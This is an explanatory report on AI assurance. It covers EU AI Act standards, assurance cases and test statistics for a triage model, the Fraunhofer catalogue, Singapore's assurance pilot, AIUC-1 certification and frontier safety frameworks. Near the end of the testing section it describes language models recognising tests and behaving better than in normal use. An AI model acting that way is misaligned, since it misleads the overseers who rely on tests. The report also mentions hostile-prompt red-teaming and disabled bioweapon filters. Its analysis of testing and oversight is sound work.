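A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that it planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. If the lender described its monthly retraining in advance, the assessment of the first version of its model could still cover the twelfth. This avoids the expense of a full assessment every month, but it makes the tests in the retraining procedure very important.

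### The standards were late, so the EU moved the deadlines

In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research service reviewed all the draft AI standards. They found problems with the drafts' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to act.

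EU lawmakers then postponed the requirements. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), late standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk requirements would have started to apply.

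| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is understandable, because small companies in particular would have had to work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy means. But the standards were always optional, so the EU could have kept the dates and asked authorities to be lenient with companies that made a reasonable attempt. Instead, job and loan applicants have to wait another 16 months for the requirements to apply. Many will wait longer, because systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

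The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the grounds for classifying AI in a product as high-risk. AI now has a safety function only if its intended purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that only helps users, saves energy or automates a task does not count. This spares companies a lot of paperwork for harmless features, but it also gives them a reason to describe a borderline feature as a convenience.

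Another change should make bias easier to find. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI. An employer could therefore test its hiring tool for bias, subject to strict safeguards, without depending on the vendor.

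### EN 18286, the first standard to get the presumption

The first cited standard is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for AI providers. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the presumption took effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

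CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* claims that "This standard changes everything". It describes EN 18286 as a framework for governance, control over a system's life cycle, and documentation. The standard applies to any sector and mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system.

Article 17 connects the organisation's procedures to each AI system. The lender might need the following for its credit model.

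| Subject of the procedure | What the lender would need for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Compliance | A rule for deciding which changes require a new conformity assessment |
| Testing | Tests to run before, during and after development, and how often |
| Data | A record of how it collected, selected and prepared the repayment histories |
| Risk management | A risk file for this model, kept up to date while the model is in use |
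| Monitoring after launch | A plan for collecting data on how the model treats real applicants |
| Serious incidents | A way for complaints staff to get a case to the people who must report it |

This is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001, which lets an organisation choose what its management system covers. Under the Act, a provider cannot leave a high-risk system out, because the duty comes with the system. (Regulated banks do get a concession. The Act treats them as meeting most of Article 17 if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law.)

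The presumption is still narrow. Each cited standard has an annex showing which of its clauses correspond to which legal requirements, and the presumption covers only those requirements. The Commission has requested separate standards for risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A lender that follows EN 18286 can therefore presume that it has the right kind of procedure for managing data, but not that its repayment data is suitable for judging couriers.

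The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, which fits slightly awkwardly with the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards. Under that checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties rather than a company's competence or resources, and a quality management standard is mostly about the company. The drafters had good reason to write one, since Article 17 requires a quality management system. However, EN 18286 provides little of the information about a model that an applicant would want.

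### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

European standards bodies prefer to reuse international standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. But the Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 because of "foundational differences" between the two in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

In ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation considers risk in relation to its own objectives, and a risk can have positive effects. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Wrongly refusing couriers could therefore be a small risk under the standard but a serious one under the Act.

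*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also says that existing international work on AI risk concentrates on organisations and their aims, whereas the Act needs standards about particular AI systems and the people they could harm. The brief calls for requirements that are precise enough to check.

This criticism is slightly overstated, because ISO/IEC 42001 does require an impact assessment. But a certified organisation decides how much weight to give the results, so a regulator could not accept certification as proof of compliance with a law written to protect people outside the organisation. Certified companies should still find EN 18286 easier to adopt, since they will already have trained staff, internal audits and controlled documents.

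### Two acceptable levels of risk for the same emergency calls

The standard on risk management could tie the presumption more closely to what a system does. Its May 2026 draft, prEN 18228, requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not set the acceptable levels. The Act does not set them either. It requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, and the residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

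Suppose two companies sell software that decides which emergency calls need an ambulance immediately. A region receives 200,000 calls a year, of which 20,000 are life-threatening. The companies' models are equally good, but they set them differently because company A accepts missing at most 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls, while company B accepts missing up to 5 in 1,000.

| | Company A | Company B |
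|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls missed | 20 | 100 |
| Other calls that get an immediate ambulance | 54,000 | 18,000 |
| Total immediate ambulances | 73,980 | 37,900 |

Company B misses 80 more emergencies a year than Company A, some of which would probably end in death. Company A sends out nearly twice as many ambulances, or 450 extra for each additional emergency it catches. In a region with few ambulances, the extra journeys could delay help for somebody having a heart attack. Each company could write down its criterion in advance, test against it, record the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable. Both could comply with a standard that does not set the levels.

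An authority might object that company A's setting proves a lower miss rate is technically feasible. Company B would reply that the lower rate creates a different risk, and it might be right. Settling this would require knowing how many ambulances the region has and deciding how to weigh a missed call against a delayed one. Neither a standards committee nor a software company is obviously the right body to decide that.

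A single numerical limit in prEN 18228 would not make sense because the standard, like NIST's framework, has to work for too many different uses. The Act also requires providers to tell the organisations that buy their systems how accurate the systems are and what risks are known. The ambulance service could therefore compare the two products, which it could not do with two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. However, its callers would have no reason to know that the region had chosen between a product that missed 20 emergencies and one that missed 100.

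The draft may still have trouble getting cited, because under the Commission's checklist a standard should also be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The Commission could decide that a company's documented criterion is not arbitrary, even if another company's is five times as strict. Or it could ask for more specific standards for particular uses, which would be better for callers but would take years to write.

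Other standards are also still in draft, including those on logging and cybersecurity. The standards shop iTeh lists Slovenian editions of the logging draft, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and the cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), both dated July 2026. Companies can buy and use these drafts, but they get no legal presumption from doing so.

The Commission cited the quality management standard about a year after the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). At that speed, it would cite the July 2026 drafts around the middle of 2027, about five months before the requirements for hiring and lending begin. A company would have little time to redesign a system that turned out not to comply. The Commission has said that it could issue guidance to fill gaps. It could also write its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, but it told the Ombudsman that it was not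 planning any unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

The Act's stated purposes include promoting "trustworthy" AI. In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford argue that the EU has conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. On their reading, the Act treats an AI system as trustworthy if experts judge its risks acceptable, and the EU then expects citizens to trust the system and use it.

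Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and found the EU's idea of trust simplistic. People's trust in a system that assesses benefit claims, for example, can depend on whether they trust the benefits office, and a conformity assessment of the software does little to change that. Laux and colleagues therefore doubt that the EU can engineer trust through regulation. Like O'Neill, they warn that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the AI is.

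The ambulance example supports their main point. The word "acceptable" does not specify who accepted the risk or who bears it. Company B's managers accepted a miss rate of 5 in 1,000, but the callers bear the risk, and many of them might have preferred company A's software or fewer false alarms. Under the ISO/IEC TS 5723 definition, trustworthiness depends on meeting stakeholders' expectations, but nobody has to ask these callers what they expect.

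In the Act's defence, regulators have to decide which products may go on sale. They can't base that decision on how much each citizen trusts the benefits office, but they can enforce a limit on risk. Most of the Act's requirements would still be useful if the EU stopped using the word "trustworthy", so Laux and colleagues' argument is stronger as a criticism of how the EU promotes the Act than as a reason to abandon risk management.

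### Who should decide what is fair?

Some seemingly technical choices in AI standards are political. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan and 60 of 100 in another. A perfect credit model would approve exactly those people. It would never wrongly refuse anyone, but its approval rates would be unequal. To equalise them, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. A standard that required equal approval rates, or prohibited considering them, would settle a political argument about lending.

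In a second article, *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe what standards bodies could do about such questions. The bodies could answer the questions themselves, but they lack democratic legitimacy and tend to exclude people without technical expertise. They could also look for an existing consensus and write it down. Where there is none, though, the decision passes to AI developers, while the finished standard gives the public a false sense of safety. The draft on risk management comes close to this, because it lets the company that sells the software, rather than the committee, decide how many missed calls are acceptable.

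Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up minutes and working documents.

These demands matter more than they would for an ordinary industry standard, because EU courts treat harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Court of Justice held this in a 2016 case about faulty building stone in Ireland. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose harmonised standards on request, since people should have free access to the law.

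The Commission replied that industry's role was reasonable, because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also pointed out that organisations representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups follow the work. The small-business organisation leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness.

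The questionnaire is weak evidence of who has influence. "Independents" could include consultants with industry clients, and the Commission admits that it holds no official statistics and cannot see most experts' affiliations. The code of conduct for meetings also forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who said what or who the speaker works for. The questionnaire counts a trade union expert who attends one meeting the same as a corporate engineer who spends half of every week writing drafts. EU funding helps, but the trade unions' average grant of €366,000 a year has to cover standards on every subject, including AI.

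The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, so the court's ruling on disclosure does not apply to them. Publishing them could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public consultation. Once the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament and member states can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

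These safeguards could catch a bad standard, but they come late. A member state that objects to a published standard has to persuade the Commission to reverse its own decision. A campaign group that comments on a draft does not know which companies argued for the wording it dislikes, or what alternatives the committee rejected.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that important questions about transparency remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of minutes and lists of participants.

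The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage the bodies to be more open. The finding does not answer the objection that experts appointed by national standards bodies should not be settling questions about fundamental rights.

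Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose "ethical disclosure by default" as a way around that objection. Standards would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and people with legitimate local authority would make the ethical choices. Both ambulance software companies would then have to publish their missed calls and false alarms at several settings, measured in the same way. The region's health authority could choose a setting that suited its number of ambulances, and voters could hold it responsible. Private lending is harder, because the lender is the local decision-maker and someone would still have to represent the couriers.

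## Testing the system itself: Fraunhofer's catalogue and Singapore's assurance pilot

Before the companies in the ambulance example could publish how many emergencies their software misses, someone would have to count them. That person could run the software on old calls whose outcomes the ambulance service already knows, or track what happens when a region uses it. Such tests give direct evidence about a system, which an audit of its maker does not. But someone still has to explain why a test result is a reason to rely on the system in a particular place.

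### An assurance case for a triage model

An assurance case is a structured explanation of this kind, made up of a claim, an argument for the claim, the evidence behind the argument, and the doubts that would defeat it. Engineers have long written similar documents for railways and nuclear plants, where flaws need to be found before they cause an accident.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model that reads a nurse's notes on each arriving patient and flags those who need a doctor immediately. The claim is that version 4 of the model is safe enough for adults in this hospital's emergency department. The hospital's doctors argue that the claim is true if four conditions hold. The evidence and the doubts might look like this.

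| Condition | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses fewer than 1% of urgent patients | It flagged all 300 urgent patients in a random sample of last year's records | The hospital sent some urgent patients home by mistake, and its records list them as non-urgent |
| It rarely flags patients who can wait | In June, it flagged 8% of them | In winter, flu makes many patients look worse than they are |
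| Nurses act on the flags | In a trial month, a doctor saw 57 of 60 flagged patients within ten minutes | The nurses knew that someone was timing them |
| The hospital runs the version it tested | The log lists version 4 every day | The supplier can change the model without changing the version number |

The second condition is necessary because a model that flagged every patient would never miss an urgent one.

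The doubts make the case more useful than a certificate. A doctor who knows that the supplier changes its software without notice can point to the last row and ask for an answer, and the hospital might respond by checking every day that the model file is identical to the one it tested. But whoever writes the case also chooses the doubts, and that is usually the organisation that wants to sell or use the system. Someone else should look for missing doubts, preferably someone who wants to find them.

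### How much 300 clean tests can support

The model caught all 300 urgent patients, but that doesn't show that it never misses one. A model that misses 1% of urgent patients would catch all 300 with a probability of 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so it would rarely pass this test.

The same reasoning works for any number of trials. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support "under 1%", and it takes 3,000 to support "under 0.1%". One failure among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

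The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will be used on. If only 30 of the 300 patients were over 80, the hospital can claim only that the failure rate for that age group is under 10%, even if all 30 trials were clean. Similarly, 300 chatbot questions may provide little more evidence than 30 if they consist of 30 originals, each reworded ten times.

The hospital also has to see every result. Suppose the model misses 1% of urgent patients, and the supplier tests it on ten separate samples of 300 urgent patients. The chance that the model misses no one in at least one sample is about 40%, and the supplier could show the hospital only that sample.

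### Fraunhofer's route from a principle to a test

The hospital still has to decide which conditions to test. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives a detailed method for doing so. It is the English edition of a catalogue that the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, a German research institute, first published in 2021. The catalogue divides trustworthiness into six dimensions: reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and how people and the system share control.

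The assessor first rates how much damage a failure in each dimension could do, and can skip any dimension rated low. Fairness might be rated low for a system that inspects car parts. Reliability can never be rated low, because if errors didn't matter, a program that gave random answers would do just as well.

For each remaining dimension, the assessor works from risks to an argument. For fairness in the triage model, the steps could be:

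1. Risk: the model learned from records in which doctors took women's chest pain less seriously, so it may miss their heart attacks.
2. Objective: urgent women are as safe with the model as urgent men.
3. Criterion: the model misses fewer than 1% of urgent patients of each sex.
4. Measures: the developer corrects the old records, tests each sex separately, lets nurses overrule the model, and repeats the test while the hospital is using it.
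5. Argument: the assessor explains how far the measures and test results meet the criterion, and what risk remains.

The last step produces something very like an assurance case. The assessor then compares the dimensions, since improving one can damage another. For example, publishing more about how a model works can help people attack it. A system that misses a criterion can still pass if the developer shows that the gap is small and unavoidable.

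The catalogue sets no minimum scores, because it has to work for very different systems. An error matters much less in software that suggests how to complete a handwritten word than in software that verifies signatures on contracts. The developer therefore chooses the limits, as it does under NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike them, the catalogue requires the developer to justify each limit for the particular system and provide evidence that the system meets it. The assessor can rely on the developer's tests or run new ones, and Poretschkin and colleagues say that running new ones gives a higher level of assurance.

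A system can also get a favourable assessment before anyone uses it. In that case, the assessor judges whether the planned monitoring would be good enough, without knowing whether it will happen.

Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, think that principles and engineering are still poorly connected. They propose a shared vocabulary that would link each part of a system to the principles it could help or harm. For instance, a recommendation engine might behave very consistently but show everyone the same popular items. They add that the vocabulary should not serve as a "stamp of approval". That is sensible, because a component that could be unfair has to be tested to find out whether it is.

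### A film that reads its viewers' faces

RIOT is an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used the Fraunhofer catalogue to assess and improve RIOT's emotion recognition. Their earlier assessment had found faults that they couldn't fix because nobody maintained the original software any more, so this time they rebuilt the model first.

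The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a model that rates all four emotions equally likely. The original software's documentation reported accuracy but didn't mention this low confidence. The researchers also couldn't check fairness, because the photographs came without information on age, sex or race.

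They then built a larger model, added a third collection of photographs, and trained the model on faces they had darkened, blurred or partly covered. They used software to estimate each person's sex, race and age, which New York's bias auditors are not allowed to do.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 70% and 66% |
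| Accuracy for white, Asian and Black people | Not measured | 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 46% |

The improvement in accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because the two models were tested on different sets of photographs. The change in confidence isn't clearly an improvement either. If the figure is an average over all the model's answers, the original model's confidence was too low and the new model's is too high, at 79% when only 68% of its answers are correct.

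Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model met the criteria for reliability and fairness. For reliability, they required an accuracy of at least 60%, a figure not taken from the catalogue. The fairness verdict is harder to accept, because the model misread more than half of the faces of people over 70. The researchers could not find more photographs of old people, and reasoned that old people are not the installation's main audience. They say the gap would need fixing before certification for other uses. Their decision is defensible for an art installation, but the verdict "fair" would mislead a care home that saw nothing else.

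They say their assessment can't prove compliance with the EU's AI Act. They assessed their own system and had time for only two of the six dimensions. The catalogue is not a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, monitoring after launch and a formal conformity assessment. EN 18286, the standard on quality management, would not determine whether 62% accuracy for Black people is acceptable. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, however well a system scores in an assessment.

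The study is better evidence for the value of testing during development. The researchers found two serious faults that the old documentation had not revealed, and they corrected most of what they found.

### What 17 organisations in Singapore's pilot found hard

Most companies do not have researchers with time to rebuild a model. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, wanted to know how ordinary organisations could test the AI they already use. Between February and May 2025, it brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms, from nine jurisdictions in all. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed the system. The tester also had to test the whole application, not just the language model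 inside it, and checking paperwork did not count as testing.

Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate answers were the most common concern, followed by breaches of rules specific to the application and by offensive or harmful content. Changi Airport measured how often its chatbot refused questions that it should have answered. MIND Interview, which makes software for screening job candidates, calculated impact ratios, the measure used in New York's compulsory audits.

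Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends what follow-up a patient needs. The tester, Softserve, compared the final recommendation with a doctor's and added two more tests. One compared the facts that the model had extracted from the reports with the correct facts, and the other ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline. Suppose a colonoscopy report mentions five polyps, but the model extracts only two and recommends the right follow-up for two. The first test would show that the recommendation is wrong, and the extra tests would show that the mistake was in reading the report.

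The polyp example also shows why an average score can mislead. A summary that gets nine facts out of ten right scores 90%, but it is useless if the tenth is the number of polyps. Even a standard measure can be ambiguous. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports everything in a summary, or only that the source contradicts nothing in it. A summary that adds "no known allergies" when the report never mentions allergies fails on the first meaning and passes on the second.

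Thirteen of the 17 projects reported difficulty finding suitable test data, the most common problem. The hospital had old patient records, but experts had to annotate them again before a computer could use them for testing. Five projects had trouble with confidentiality and related restrictions, and three with applications that gave different answers to the same question.

Most testers used another language model to judge the answers, since experts can't read thousands of them. PwC, one of the testing firms, warns that a judge from the same family of models as the application could be biased, though the firm had not seen this happen. A judge can also miss mistakes. If it misses one failure in five, 300 trials with no detected failures support only the claim that the failure rate is under 1.25%.

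Most tests in the pilot had a few hundred cases, so even a perfect result would typically show, at best, that the failure rate was under 1%. At a rate just below that, a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day could still give nearly 100 bad answers daily. Detecting rarer failures takes far more tests than people tend to expect. Catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI gives in a guest article in the report. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is only 63%.

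The organisers did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but it means the pilot is evidence about how to test applications, not about how well these 17 work. The participants had also agreed to let an outsider test their systems, and companies with something to hide are less likely to agree to that.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. Projects last up to three months and end with a published case study or report, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

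### AIUC-1: tests, a certificate and insurance

Companies can now buy a certificate for AI agents that is based partly on tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched its AIUC-1 standard in 2025. In August 2026, Lovable, whose software lets people without technical training build apps, became the first coding-agent platform to be certified, as Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*. The standard has 51 requirements, including some on human oversight and keeping passwords secret, and testers attack each certified agent again every quarter.

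Sensiba, a firm that sells AIUC-1 audits, says that the auditor must review the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it gets a certificate. These checks provide much more direct evidence than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the auditor may never see any code. But the 3/n rule doesn't apply to hostile prompts. Even if 3,000 attacks fail, more than 0.1% of future attacks may succeed, because attackers don't choose their methods at random and will keep using one that works.

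AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance, as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. It also helps clients to correct their shortcomings before it tests them, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, which contributed to the standard. ISO/IEC 42006 would not let a certifier give its clients that kind of advice. Separate firms, including Schellman and Sensiba, carry out the audits, but the client chooses the firm and decides which of its agents to certify. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to the companies that paid them.

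In their defence, AIUC's founders argue that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it will lose money if certified agents fail. Car insurers developed crash-test standards because they had to pay for the crashes, and AIUC's Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI agents need independent testers too.

This argument is good to the extent that AIUC itself bears the losses. Lovable's customers have cover through Lloyd's of London, so a buyer should ask who would pay a claim. If other insurers pay and AIUC mainly earns commission, a failure would cost it far less. Insurance also covers only the failures listed in the policy. A customer whose data leaks may be able to claim, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by an agent probably can't.

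The scheme gained an influential partner in October 2026, when the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification with AIUC. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). Buyers should still ask who ran the tests and which version of which agent they tested.

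### Keeping the results current

AIUC tests certified agents every quarter because agents change. Its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, access to more tools, and a new group of customers. AIUC adds that tests of the underlying model alone can't establish whether an agent built on it is under proper control. AIUC earns money from repeat tests, so it benefits from a long list, but every item on it could change how an agent behaves. An international testing exercise described by NIST also found that results may depend on the exact model version and on quantisation, which means storing a model's numbers less precisely to reduce the computing power it needs.

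If the supplier replaces version 4 of the triage model with version 5, the 300 clean trials are evidence about a model the hospital no longer uses. The hospital can rerun the same records, which would quickly reveal a serious fault. But if the supplier has used those records to correct the model, passing again is much weaker evidence, and the hospital needs new cases. Suppose 6,000 patients arrive each month and 5% of them are urgent. The hospital then needs a month to collect 300 new urgent cases. If the supplier updates the model monthly, it will replace each version just as the hospital has enough cases to judge it. The hospital could insist on fewer updates or share its results with other hospitals that use the same version.

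New users cause a similar problem even if the model doesn't change. If the hospital starts using version 4 for children, it has no clean trials for them, because every patient in the sample was an adult.

A system that behaves differently during tests is harder to deal with. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until it was over. A language model can pick up on signs of a test, such as an artificial scenario, and behave better than it would in normal use, even if nobody planned this. More trials would not help, since even 30,000 without a failure would be evidence only about its behaviour in tests. Testers can make their cases more realistic or check a random sample of real use, but behaviour that changes under test remains a serious problem for outside tests of the most advanced models. A simple triage model can't tell that it is being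 tested, but the nurses in the trial month could, and they may have acted differently as a result.

An organisation that tests its systems well therefore still needs good management. Someone at the hospital has to find out that version 5 has arrived, get doctors to label new cases, and have the authority to go back to version 4 if the results are bad. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign such responsibilities. If nobody is responsible for reading the supplier's update notices, the hospital could use version 5 for months while relying on version 4's test results.

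## Frontier AI developers: their own safety frameworks and outside review

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have written rules for dangers such as people using AI to build biological weapons, or AI research speeding up until nobody can control the results. These frontier safety frameworks serve much the same purpose as a risk management standard, except that each company writes and revises its own. For these dangers, companies have no past cases to check their models against, as a hospital does when it checks a triage model against old records of which patients turned out to be urgent.

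A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which describe things a model might become able to do, such as giving substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer promises to add stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. These could be filters that block dangerous conversations, or tighter security around the model's weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to copy to run the model.

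METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks.

### Who decides that a threshold is met

Frontier AI developers make the decisions under their own safety frameworks. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, management decides, and a board committee oversees both. Anthropic also makes its own determinations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary.

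Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to stop on its own while competitors continue (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that explain why it is proceeding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company can use these reports to signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

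There is a reasonable argument for this change, since a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers to a careless one. But a threshold protects the public less if a company that reaches it has to explain itself rather than stop.

Anthropic can also go ahead partly because its model would add little to the danger that competitors already create. In that case, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve the risk report. Version 3.0 of its framework required outside review only if the model was both "highly capable" and covered by a report that Anthropic considered "significantly redacted". GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Anthropic therefore judged for itself whether it needed a reviewer. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

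Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The changes since February included new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, according to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Some revision is sensible when the technology changes this quickly, but it makes a claim to have stayed below a threshold hard to interpret without knowing which version the company used.

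### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned these voluntary promises into legal duties. It applies mainly to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that covers their thresholds, safeguards, security, and use of outside assessors. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and report how far outsiders took part.

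The law requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties, which could be very limited, but does not require an outside audit. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these duties cover.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks signatories to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, along with a report on each model. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act's binding requirements for the most capable models. Signatories have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where the summaries help to assess or reduce the risks.

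The code requires independent evaluators to test a model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. This requirement is closer to an outside check than anything in SB 53. But the evaluators test only the model, and the code lets the company assess whether it has followed its own framework.

### Scoring the promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises made in 2023. They wrote a detailed rubric for each promise and gave credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

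A company that scores zero here may still have excellent security for its weights and say nothing about it, partly because a detailed description could help a thief. Other transparency scores have the same problem. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, gives Anthropic no credit on whether it names its five largest sources of usage data for training. That is a fair mark for disclosure, but it isn't evidence about how the company handled the data.

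*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practices from all the other frameworks would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify the risk the company would tolerate or specify a capability at which it would pause development.

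The two studies measure different things, and neither directly measures whether companies follow their frameworks. A company could follow or ignore its framework regardless of the framework's quality, so checking requires someone to compare what the company promised with what it did, using internal records. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best published example of such a comparison.

### Anthropic's certificate and the missing filters

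Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman. The announced scope was the company's AI management system, not any Claude model, and all the models discussed below were released after the announcement.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for eleven months in conversations with contractors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these conversations amounted to 133 million exchanges. As a result, the company downgraded its February assessment of the risk.

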